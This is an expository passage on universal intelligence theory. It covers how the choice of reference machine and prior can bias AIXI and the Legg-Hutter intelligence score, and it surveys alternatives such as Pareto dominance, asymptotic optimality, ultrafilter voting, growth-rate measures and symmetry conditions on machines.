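AIXI can still learn that π is going badly, and it may abandon π if the rewards stop and it expects less than ε from continuing. An examiner can therefore use the theorem to hold AIXI to any policy that keeps earning a little, but not indefinitely to one that visibly earns nothing. Leike and Hutter give the example of a prediction task that pays 1 for every correct bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, and would do better by guessing at random. Similarly, it can get stuck on one slot machine out of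 several, as long as that machine pays something. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still used the dogmatic prior as its main example of a universal prior under which AIXI fails to learn to act optimally.

The threat can make AIXI follow π for any chosen finite number of cycles, $k$. There are finitely many histories of $k$ cycles, and after each of them π has some positive expected reward under ξ. If ε is smaller than the smallest of these expectations, AIXI follows π for all $k$ cycles. With a discount of 5 percent per cycle, an AIXI that follows π for 100 cycles has a value within 0.006 of π's in every environment, including environments that no program could compute.

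### Biased examiners and biased agents

A universal prior has two separate jobs in this theory. The examiner uses one to weight the environments, and AIXI uses one as its initial beliefs. Either can be the biased one:

| | Examiner uses an ordinary machine | Examiner uses a rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI uses an ordinary machine | Highest possible score | Can score close to 0 |
| AIXI uses a rigged machine | Can score close to the minimum | Highest possible score, if both use the same machine |

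Leike and Hutter's corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid" shows that AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score close to the minimum even when the intelligence measure uses an ordinary reference machine. The minimum, slightly above 0, belongs to an agent that does everything AIXI does but aims for the least reward. No program can be this agent, but a program that stores the agent's first $k$ moves in a table can score as close to the minimum as one likes if $k$ is large enough. The table is a computable policy, so some dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it.

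AIXI can be made to score badly without changing AIXI itself, by changing the reference machine used to score it. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to maximum reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. The same method works against any other deterministic agent.

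Whoever chooses the prior can also use it to raise a particular agent's score. For any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter note that this includes the policy of doing nothing. They prove the result using the dogmatic prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score under whichever prior it uses, and with the dogmatic prior it behaves almost exactly like the chosen policy, so that policy's score must be almost as high.

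A score close to the maximum can still be well below 1. The dogmatic prior leaves the chosen policy's score unchanged and lowers the scores of agents that depart from it. If doing nothing scored 0.3 under the ordinary prior, it still scores 0.3, but hardly any agent can do better. An examiner who wants doing nothing to score 0.99 can instead use the mixing lemma to give a weight of 0.99 to an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle until the agent does something.

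That second method would work much less well on AIXI. If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 in every cycle and the first reward is 0.4, AIXI drops it at once. The environment ν in the dogmatic prior is more elaborate because AIXI's updating would otherwise rule it out, so ν matches ξ on every history AIXI will actually encounter. The examiner never updates, so even a crude bias in the score is permanent.

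If the agent's lifetime is finite, the result covers every deterministic policy, including the incomputable ones, because the agent can face only finitely many situations and a finite table can list the policy's action in each. For each policy, there is a universal prior under which its actions are the only optimal ones as long as the agent has followed the policy so far. This differs from the indifference prior, which is a single prior under which all policies tie.

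In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that he expected it to be universally optimal. Leike argues that the corollaries seriously challenge this claim, and that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter and Legg co-wrote with others, describes universal AI, the ideal behind AIXI, as theoretically well understood. This is true of the mathematics, but each reference machine has its own AIXI, which scores highest on that machine's scale. On some machines, this agent does nothing for its first thousand cycles.

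### How many bits a bias costs

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural. One way to make that charge precise is to ask how long the translators between a rigged machine and an ordinary one have to be. They give upper limits for both directions, and Leike later added a third machine:

| Prior | Bits to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one | Bits to run the rigged machine on the ordinary one |
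|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)$ + constant |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ + constant |
| Gödel prior | 0 | $K(U)+K(\text{PA})$ + constant |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine imitate itself, and PA stands for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

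The figure in the first column is small for the dogmatic prior. If ε is 0.01, the ordinary machine's environments keep a hundredth of their old weight, and since $2^7$ is 128, a translator of 7 bits is enough. This uses the proof in Leike's thesis, which gives ν and ξ the weights $1-\varepsilon$ and ε. The weights in the 2015 proof are about half as large, which requires one more bit. With 20 bits, ε can be as small as a millionth, and AIXI then keeps following the dogmatic policy until it expects less than a millionth of the available reward.

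These 7 bits are not enough for everything in the corollaries, because they keep AIXI on the policy only while it expects more than 0.01 from following it. To guarantee that AIXI follows the policy for $k$ cycles, however bad its luck, ε must be smaller than the lowest value it might expect during those cycles, which may be far below 0.01. A smaller ε requires a longer translator.

In the other direction, the translator's length grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, because a program that imitates the rigged machine has to include the policy. Making AIXI conform to a million-bit chess program could take a translator of about a million bits, while making it conform to "always do nothing" takes very few bits beyond the unavoidable overhead. The least sensible policies are therefore among those that need the shortest translators. Hibbard's chess machine has a similar asymmetry. With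 $n=10$, it needs only 11 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. But if chess had a complexity of 1,000 bits on the ordinary machine and has 1 bit on the new one, a translator that lets the ordinary machine run the new machine's programs must have at least 999 bits.

The reference machine that makes AIXI fail on its first action seems to need only a short translator in each direction. It isn't in the table, but its translators can be measured in the same way. With ε = 0.01, 7 bits are enough in one direction. In the other, the translator has to specify ε and the single action that leads to hell, which takes little information if there are only a few possible actions. A rule that excluded machines containing a chess program might well allow this one.

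The indifference prior has the opposite pattern from a complex dogma. Its machine, which flips actions according to a key, is easy to describe even for a long lifetime, because the number 1,000,000 has a short description. But each of the ordinary machine's programs becomes longer by the length of the key, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles.

Unlike the previous examples, the Gödel prior changes no weights. It targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length for proofs that a given program never overstates its expected reward. It runs only programs that pass this test, and follows the one that has the highest estimate. Leike modifies the reference machine so that in cycle $k$ it first spends $k$ steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it ever found one, it would output an impossible value of 2.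 Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, so its output is always identical to the ordinary machine's. But by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never prove that the impossible value won't appear, and no program passes the test, however much time and memory AIXItl has.

Every agent has the same Legg-Hutter score on both machines, so the Gödel prior is not evidence that the score is biased. It shows that an agent that relies on proofs can also depend on how the reference machine is written down, even when the machine's behaviour is the same.

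### How far the results reach

These theorems are existence proofs. They show that for a given policy some universal machine favours it, which is enough to refute the claim that any universal machine will do. They don't show that two machines people would actually propose, such as two well-known programming languages, disagree about any particular pair of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise concludes only that it is possible to choose a bad prior. So when Leike and Hutter call the Legg-Hutter score "entirely subjective", they go beyond their proofs unless nothing constrains the choice of machine. If there were a principled way to rule out the strange machines, the theorems would not settle whether the remaining ones agree on most comparisons that anyone cares about.

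Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI at least succeeds in narrower classes of problems, such as choosing between slot machines or predicting a sequence for reward. They find that no one can show that it does without further assumptions about the reference machine. Anyone who calls the score task-neutral would therefore have to supply and defend those assumptions.

Some failures of AIXI don't depend on a strange reference machine. Leike presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that holds for every universal prior. In one environment, one action reliably gives a reward of 1/2, while the other begins a long detour with no reward. After enough unrewarded detours, AIXI stops taking them. A second environment behaves identically up to that point and then changes so that exploring would bring more reward. AIXI never discovers the change, and from then on its value is 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau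 calls this the good enough effect. AIXI still ranks highest on its own scale, but even a perfectly natural reference machine, if there is one, would not make it learn to act well in every environment.

A dogmatic prior can also fail to trap an agent in some settings, such as ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the agent sees the full current state and can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. A prior that contains only such environments cannot include the threat of an inescapable hell. Leike reports that an AIXI-type agent with such a prior learns to act optimally, provided that the stretch of future it takes into account keeps growing. If that stretch has a fixed limit, a punishment that outlasts it is as effective as an eternal one, and a dogmatic prior can trap the agent again. This protection requires a much narrower set of environments than the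 Legg-Hutter score includes, and it protects only the agent. An examiner who restricts the score to ergodic environments still has to decide how much weight each one gets, and can still give nearly all of it to one that suits a chosen agent.

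## Whether agents can be ranked without weighting environments

If any choice of weights can favour some agents, one might try to rank agents without weights. The simplest way is by dominance. One agent dominates another if its value is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. An agent that no other agent dominates is Pareto optimal, a term from economics.

One agent ranks above another under every choice of weights only if it dominates the other. If agent 1 dominates agent 2, it scores higher under every universal prior, because it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and every environment has some weight. But if agent 2 does better in even one environment, an examiner can make it score higher overall by giving that environment nearly all the weight.

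Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. An agent that dominated AIXI would score higher than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine, and no agent does. This holds for every reference machine, so Pareto optimality seemed to be a merit of AIXI that did not depend on the choice of machine.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. AIXI and the policy of doing nothing are therefore both Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose agent 2 dominated agent 1.

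1. The agents must act differently somewhere, or they would have the same value everywhere. Take a history in which both have acted alike so far, but agent 1 now chooses the action α and agent 2 chooses something else.
2. Build an environment that repeats the observations and rewards of this history, whatever the agent does, up to the point where the agents part. If the next action is α, the environment pays 1 in every cycle from then on. Otherwise it pays 0 for ever.
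3. Both agents earn the same until they part. After that agent 1 earns everything and agent 2 earns nothing, so agent 1 does better here.
4. This environment is computable, because a program only has to store a finite history and one action. The agents themselves need not be computable.

Agent 2 is therefore worse than agent 1 in at least one computable environment, so it doesn't dominate agent 1. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". Leike later extended the proof to agents that act at random, where α is an action that agent 1 is more likely to take than agent 2 is.

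The advantage can be tiny if the agents don't differ until late and later rewards are discounted, but a single loss of any size rules out dominance.

On a short list of environments, dominance can still rank agents. Take Legg and Hutter's alternating game, which pays for switching between two actions, and add a mirror image that pays for repeating the last action:

| | Value when switching pays | Value when repeating pays |
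|---|---|---|
| Always alternates | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Always plays up | 0 | 1/4 |

Dominance ranks all three agents when the list contains only the first game, but no agent dominates another once the second is added. Limiting the list to environments with simple inner workings doesn't help much. Leike and Hutter point out that a buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the theorem already holds for the class of finite-state environments whose state the agent can't fully see. Dominance can rank many agents only if someone leaves out a great many buddy environments, which means choosing the tasks.

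### Success in the long run

Buddy environments can punish an agent for ever for one early choice. A more forgiving test would ignore early mistakes and ask only whether the agent eventually acts optimally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two versions of this test. Both look at the gap between the best value that any policy could achieve from the present point onwards and the value that the agent's own policy will achieve:

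$$\Delta_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle $t$, and value means a share of the discounted reward still to come. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of all the gaps so far goes to zero. An agent with a gap of 1/2 in cycles 1, 10, 100 and every later power of ten, and no gap in other cycles, meets the weak condition but not the strong one. After a million cycles its average gap is 0.0000035, but the gap still returns to 1/2 at each later power of ten.

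Neither version contains any weights, since the agent has to succeed in every environment. AIXI fails both, because the "good enough" effect can make it stop exploring too soon. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would pass the weak version, but Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can.

BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis, passes the weak test by adding exploration. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, it stops pursuing reward for a while and does whatever it expects to be most informative. The threshold falls over time, but with a suitable prior there is only a finite amount to learn, so these periods become rarer. The proof requires the agent's planning horizon to grow more slowly than time.

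Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists the strong form as impossible. In his thesis a year later, Leike stresses that the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. An agent can never safely stop exploring, because the environment might change just after it stops. If its policy is deterministic, each new round of exploration is certain before it begins, so the agent's value drops every time and the gap between that value and the optimal one never converges to zero.

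Exploring at random removes this difficulty. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$. It can expect to explore about 7 times in the first thousand cycles and about 14 times in the first million, and it never stops exploring for good. But in any late cycle, exploration is so unlikely that it hardly lowers the agent's value.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to build an agent, Inq, that passes the strong test in every computable environment. Inq considers informative expeditions of every length, and is more likely to take the next step of one if it expects to learn more from the whole expedition. It decides at each step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would make its value drop sharply again and again. The proof assumes that Inq doesn't become more and more farsighted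 as it ages. Inq starts from a universal prior, but the guarantee holds whichever reference machine defines that prior.

Asymptotic optimality avoids the choice of machine, but it barely ranks agents, because each one either passes or fails. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable agent passes. Putnam's construction against computable predictors works here too. If the agent has two actions, a program can reward only the action that the agent is less likely to take next. The agent then gets at most about half of the reward, while another policy could get all of it. Deep Blue, the crude learner and an agent that tosses coins therefore all fail.

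A shorter list of environments makes the test easier. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally in every cycle if it faces one of a finite list of deterministic environments, which someone has to choose. Roughly speaking, the agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that it hasn't yet ruled out. If the rewards differ from what that environment would give, the agent can cross it off the list, and this can happen only finitely many times.

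An agent can pass the test regardless of what it does in any finite period. For example, it could do nothing for a trillion cycles and then start running Inq from scratch. It would still pass under a fixed rate of discount, because what remains of the environment at that point is itself a computable environment.

### Traps

The gap compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, however bad that position is. In the heaven-and-hell environment, where the first action determines every reward, an agent in hell has a gap of zero from cycle 2 onwards, since no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion because an agent can satisfy it by entering traps. An agent can satisfy strong asymptotic optimality in the same way.

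Passing the test may even require recklessness. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, in the sense that, with probability 1, every event definable in terms of the agent's history either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. They assume that the true environment never gives the agent a chance to earn close to the maximum reward for ever. The agent then always has a reason to explore, because some environment that it hasn't ruled out offers more.

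If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer do itself serious harm. They acknowledge that this reading fits a robot or a person better than a chess program. But the theorem makes asymptotic optimality look like a poor definition of intelligence, since people don't usually think an intelligent agent has to try every dangerous thing at least once.

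One could instead measure regret, the reward an agent loses from the start compared with the best policy. Regret does penalise falling into traps. But Leike gives two environments that differ only in which of two actions is the good one, and every policy has large regret in at least one of them. An agent that commits to either action loses a reward of 1 per cycle in the environment where that action is bad. To prove that average regret goes to zero, Leike has to assume that agents can recover from their mistakes, which excludes many computable environments.

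Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest standard. Their agent, Mentee, explores by letting a mentor choose some of its actions. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to the mentor. This is safer than trying everything, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, and someone has to choose the mentor.

### Letting environments vote

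Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares agents directly instead of giving each one a number. Each environment is treated as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie, regardless of the margin. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

The votes still need a rule for settling the result. A simple majority doesn't work, because each side may have infinitely many votes. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that, with finitely many voters, any rule that meets two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator: the rule must respect a unanimous preference, and the result between two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. The economists Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that, with infinitely many voters, a rule can meet both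 conditions without a dictator, and that the rules which meet both correspond to ultrafilters.

An ultrafilter is a specification of which sets of voters can win an election. It has to satisfy four requirements:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters who belong to both of two winning sets also form a winning set.
- For any set of voters, either that set wins or everybody else does.

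The third requirement prevents cycles. If the environments where A beats B form a winning set, and so do those where B beats C, then the environments in both sets also form a winning set, and A beats C in all of them.

If a single environment can win alone, it is a dictator, and intelligence is just performance on one task. Alexander rejects this because a blind agent could match any other agent's score on that task by replaying the other agent's actions. He is mainly interested in free ultrafilters, which have no dictator. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can win. For example, suppose two environments could win together but the first could not win alone. Then the set of all environments except the first would also win, and so would the overlap of the two winning sets. That overlap contains only the second environment, which would therefore be a dictator, contradicting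 the assumption that the ultrafilter is free.

This reverses the Legg-Hutter score's emphasis on simple environments. If each environment appears once on the list of voters, the votes of all those with a complexity of 100 bits or less make no difference to the result. The same is true of chess and every other task people will ever set, because there are only finitely many of them. Alexander's definition also allows a specialised list, such as games against an endless series of chess programs, but then people are again choosing the tasks.

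Choosing an ultrafilter instead of a reference machine makes the ranking no less arbitrary. If two deterministic agents behave differently, each earns more reward than the other in infinitely many computable deterministic environments, because its buddy environment has endless variants that give different amounts of reward. For any infinite set of these environments, some free ultrafilter lets that set decide the ranking. One free ultrafilter therefore ranks the first agent higher, another ranks the second higher, and a third ranks them equal, since infinitely many environments ignore what the agent does. The invariance theorem guarantees that a large enough lead survives a change of reference machine, but a lead can survive every change of free ultrafilter only if the other agent does better in at most finitely many environments.

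Alexander's results about teams show how much the ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter. He combines two agents, A and B, into a team that acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Either the "even" environments or the "odd" ones form a winning set, so the team always ties with A or with B. If A is brilliant and B is hopeless, the team counts as brilliant or hopeless depending on the ultrafilter, and the environments in the other group don't affect the result.

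Nobody can look up which half that is, either. An examiner can at least write down a reference machine, whereas mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that it is impossible to exhibit one.

Alexander doesn't claim to have removed the arbitrary choice. He calls the ultrafilter a "master-parameter" that collects many such choices, including how to discount later rewards, and thinks it is better to leave them open than to build them into the definition. He sees it as an advantage that different ultrafilters can rank agents differently, since they may correspond to different kinds of intelligence. His definition is simple enough to prove theorems about, but it doesn't show which of two agents is more intelligent.

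### Ranking predictors by the opponents they defeat

In 2011 Hibbard proposed a measure based on a game between two programs. In each round, a predictor guesses its opponent's next bit, and the opponent tries to make the guess wrong. Hibbard ranks predictors by how fast their defeated opponents' computing time grows with the round number $n$. For example, an opponent whose computing time grows like $n^2$ may use about 10,000 steps in round 100 and a million in round 1,000.

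Suppose that defeating an opponent means guessing all its bits correctly from some round on. A predictor with enough time can defeat every opponent that stays within a given time limit by going through the possible programs one by one and following the first that fits the opponent's moves so far. Each wrong guess eliminates a program, so the wrong guesses eventually stop. But an opponent with enough time to run the predictor can always play the opposite of its guess, so every computable predictor loses to some slower opponent. A better predictor can defeat all opponents up to a higher time limit, and this produces the ranking.

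This ranking does not use program length, so changing the machine cannot introduce a factor of $2^c$. The ranking still depends somewhat on the machine, because machines differ in speed. For example, to check whether a string of $n$ symbols reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of $n^2$ steps, while one with two tapes needs only on the order of $n$.

Ranking predictors by their opponents' growth rates also requires choosing how to measure growth. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate the general idea from Hibbard's particular measure, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", and survey several alternatives. One uses Big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, so $n^2$ and $50n^2$ count as the same rate. Some growth rates can't be ordered this way. If one running time is $n$ in even rounds and $n^2$ in odd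 rounds, and another is the reverse, neither grows faster than the other. A classification based on such rates can therefore leave two predictors unranked.

The measure avoids weighting environments by using only one kind of task. A predictor in this game has no delayed rewards to plan for and no traps to avoid, and its guesses affect only the opponent's later moves. Alexander and Hibbard therefore claim only that the measure can be used indirectly for agents with general intelligence. Even as a measure of prediction, it favours brute force. If only eventual victory counts, a predictor that searches through billions of programs before it gets anything right can rank above one that learns ordinary patterns after ten examples.

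## Whether some reference machine is the natural one

Since dropping the weights leaves no useful ranking, a defender of the Legg-Hutter score needs a reason to prefer some reference machines to others. Hardly anyone thinks that a machine with a one-bit program for chess is as good a choice as an ordinary one, but it is hard to explain why without already assuming that some machines are more natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the major problem is agreeing on a formal definition of a "natural" Turing machine. It adds that this amounts to finding a natural way to encode things as strings, which leaves the core problem unsolved even though it may sound easier.

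### The smallest machine

One could pick the universal machine with the fewest rules. A Turing machine's rules form a table with one entry for each combination of internal state and tape symbol, so the number of states times the number of symbols is a simple measure of the machine's size. A machine with chess built in would need a much larger table than a universal machine needs, so this criterion would exclude it without a specific ban on chess.

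This measure doesn't single out one machine. Yurii Rogozhin built a universal machine with four states and six symbols, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods built one with six states and four symbols, so both have a size of 24. Even if someone found a smaller machine, swapping two symbols throughout its table would give another machine of the same size, which could assign different program lengths. The measure also applies to only one model of computation, and counting the instructions of a programming language instead would favour other machines.

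A small table also doesn't guarantee short programs. Suppose a machine D runs the programs of an ordinary machine, but only if every bit is written twice, as 00 or 11. D can still compute everything the ordinary machine can, but its programs are twice as long. On the ordinary machine, an environment with a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. On D those programs take 20 and 40 bits, and the factor is about a million. No translator of fixed length makes up the difference, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply to D. Very small universal machines often need elaborate encodings of their input, which can lengthen programs in a similar way.

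For this reason the theory uses stricter definitions of a universal machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) distinguishes two of them. Solomonoff required that, for every other machine, the universal machine can imitate it exactly when a fixed string is placed before the input. Kolmogorov required only that, for every other machine, the universal machine's shortest programs are at most a constant longer. Every machine that meets Solomonoff's condition also meets Kolmogorov's, and D meets neither. Young separates three such classes. Solomonoff's and Kolmogorov's conditions exclude wasteful machines, but the chess machine meets both because it runs any ordinary program after an 11-bit prefix.

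### Short translators to a standard machine

Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between the reference machine and some standard machine. This would exclude a machine with a long chess program built in. But they point out that the standard machine would still have to be chosen. If the chess machine were the standard, it would pass because it needs no translator to itself, and an ordinary machine would fail because it lacks a short way to play chess.

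People could agree on a standard machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Individuals could still write programs in their preferred languages by keeping interpreters as part of their own background information. The paper argues that the specific choice matters little as long as the agreed machine also keeps certain constants small.

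Choosing the reference machine by convention is reasonable for a theory whose results hold up to a constant, and *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* describes the choice as usually irrelevant to theorems about the complexity of strings. Agreeing on a machine would also let examiners reproduce each other's scores. But it would not make the ranking less arbitrary, because changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents. The metre is also a convention, but measuring in feet instead never changes which of two people is taller.

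### Machines that imitate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to do without a standard by comparing all universal machines with each other. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. If you toss a coin a million times, the resulting string $s$ almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits on an ordinary machine. A bad machine could have a one-bit program for $s$, as Hibbard's has for chess, and run ordinary programs with one extra bit added to each. The ordinary machine would need about a million bits to imitate it.

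To turn this into a number for each machine, he uses a random walk. At each step, a universal machine reads one random bit. It then treats the rest of its input as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit. A machine's weight is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the ordinary one to the bad one with probability 1/1000 and back with probability 1/2. It would spend about 99.8 percent of its time at the ordinary machine and the rest at the bad one. Müller wanted to use these shares of time, called a stationary distribution, as weights for averaging over all universal machines. For sequence prediction, at least, Young's result implies that this average would be the prior of one particular machine, so the method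 would have produced a reference machine that nobody had picked by hand.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses a machine $M_1$ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. At the first block that contains only zeros, it passes the rest of the input to an ordinary machine. $M_1$ is universal, since starting its input with a single 0 makes it behave like the ordinary machine. If the first bit is 1, $M_1$ turns into a machine $M_2$ that waits for two zeros, then perhaps into $M_3$, which waits for three. The walk leaves this path at $M_i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, so the probability that it never leaves is

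$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\dots\approx0.289 .$$

From $M_1$, which Müller compares to a computer virus, the walk therefore has at least a 29 percent chance of continuing through new machines forever and never returning. Every universal machine can imitate every other, so a walk that starts anywhere can reach $M_1$ and then never return to it. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at any particular machine goes to zero, and shares of zero can't add up to 1.

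A second proof better explains why the method fails. Take a computable rule that exchanges strings, such as one that swaps $s$ with the string 0 and leaves all others alone. If we apply the rule to the output of every machine, each machine becomes another machine, but the pattern of which machines imitate which, and how much extra program length each imitation needs, stays exactly the same. The ordinary machine becomes one with a very short program for $s$, and nothing in the pattern distinguishes it from the original. A distribution derived from the pattern alone must therefore give $s$ the same probability as the string 0, and by similar exchanges the same probability as infinitely many other strings. This probability can't be positive, because the total would exceed 1.

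Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller's example starts with a short string $u$ of at least two bits and a suitable universal machine. The set admits only machines that start imitating the chosen machine whenever $u$ appears in their input, which keeps bringing the walk back. But if $u$ has two bits, the set's version of the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight, so whoever chose it has largely decided the result. Exchanging the outputs of all the machines in the set also gives a different set that works equally well.

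Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine must fail, because people can always rename the objects that their strings describe. For example, a description of the particles in a box of gas can list the positions before or after the velocities, and the two lists may differ in complexity. He argues for this general conclusion but does not prove it, since his proofs cover only rules that treat a machine and its renamed copy alike. A rule that counts states and symbols need not do that, but anyone who proposes such a rule has to explain why the number of states and symbols should affect a measure of intelligence.

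This problem directly affects the Legg-Hutter score. An environment's complexity is the complexity of its number on a list, and reordering the list can swap two environments' complexities, and therefore their weights, without changing the machine. So the examiner would need a natural list as well as a natural reference machine.

### Symmetry between reward and punishment

One can also look for conditions that every acceptable machine should meet, rather than for one best machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose one in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so environments can punish agents as well as reward them. Each environment then has a dual, which works the same way except that every reward becomes an equal punishment and vice versa. Each agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if it confused rewards with punishments.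 An agent's total reward in an environment is the negative of its dual's total in the dual environment.

Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if every environment is exactly as complex as its dual. On such a machine, the score of an agent's dual is always the negative of the agent's own score:

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi).$$

Given a suitable encoding of environments, adding one bit to every program can make any reference machine symmetric. The bit encodes a keyword at the start of the program, either POS or NEG, and NEG reverses the rewards. Alexander and Hutter regard this as removing a bias, because using positive numbers for rewards is only a convention.

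On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, because its gains and losses cancel out between each environment and its dual. Deep Blue is such an agent, since it plays to win whatever the reward signal is. It would score 0 even if chess had the shortest program of all.

An examiner can still favour a slightly different chess-playing program under this symmetry. Suppose we add the two keywords to Hibbard's chess machine with $n=10$. Chess and its dual now have two-bit programs and a weight of 1/4 each, while all other environments together still have a weight of less than 0.001. If a small early reward reveals whether the environment rewards winning or losing, a chess-playing program that checks this first, and can lose on purpose as reliably as it can win, scores almost 1/2. Alexander and Hutter also construct a rigged symmetric machine, to prove something else.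 One environment and its dual dominate the score on that machine, and no program can work out from an agent's code whether the agent's score is positive or negative.

They also suggest a similar condition for actions: renaming an agent's actions should not change its score. This would remove the bias of the heaven-and-hell environment, in which the first action determines every reward. If the agent has two actions, α and β, the environment in which α leads to heaven would have the same weight as the one in which β does, so neither action would have an advantage. But if renaming the actions separately in each cycle also made no difference, all agents with a finite lifetime would get the same score, as they do under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between environments the score should ignore.

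Alexander and Hutter don't claim that symmetry leaves only one choice of machine. They suggest that dependence on the machine could even be useful, since there may be many kinds of intelligence, and an examiner who wants to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments are easy to program.

### Physics and bodies

Eray Özkural proposes using the universe as the reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This makes program length a physical quantity, so nobody has to choose an abstract machine.

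However, if volume takes the place of K, the weights depend heavily on the unit of volume. A unit half as large would double every volume, which would change the weights in the same way as the doubled programs of machine D. Physics offers a unit that doesn't come from human convention, the Planck length, but a cubic nanometre contains about $10^{77}$ cubic Planck lengths. Making a machine one cubic nanometre larger would then divide its environment's weight by about 2 to the power of $10^{77}$, so practically only the environment with the smallest machine would count. It would also be hard in practice to find the smallest machine for a message, because this requires knowing a great deal of physics that induction is supposed to help discover.

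A less literal version would choose a reference machine that resembles the world. Shane Legg and Joel Veness consider this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They expect a machine like the programming language Lisp to give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly, and one like Prolog, a language built on logical rules, to give more weight to environments with a logical structure. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. If a machine resembled reality closely enough, it would weight each challenge by how likely it is in the real world. Legg and Veness think this would be the best choice among complex machines, because people want agents that can deal with real problems. That is a good reason to use such a machine, but not a neutral one. How likely a challenge is also depends on who faces it, since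 a whale and a stockbroker meet different problems in the same world.

Ranking different agents requires one reference machine for all of them, so the machine can't be tied to each agent's body by giving short programs to whatever its senses and limbs handle directly. A bat and a person would then have different machines, and comparing their scores would be like comparing marks from two different exams.

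### The machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff came to regard the dependence on the machine as useful, because a forecaster who already knows something about the world can choose a machine on which the more likely hypotheses have shorter programs. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* accepts that the reference machine may encode the observer's subjective knowledge, but goes on to argue for an objective machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that giving a machine finite background information is equivalent to changing the machine. If a machine consults a finite string of background information, one can build that string into another universal machine, which then gives the same results with no background information.

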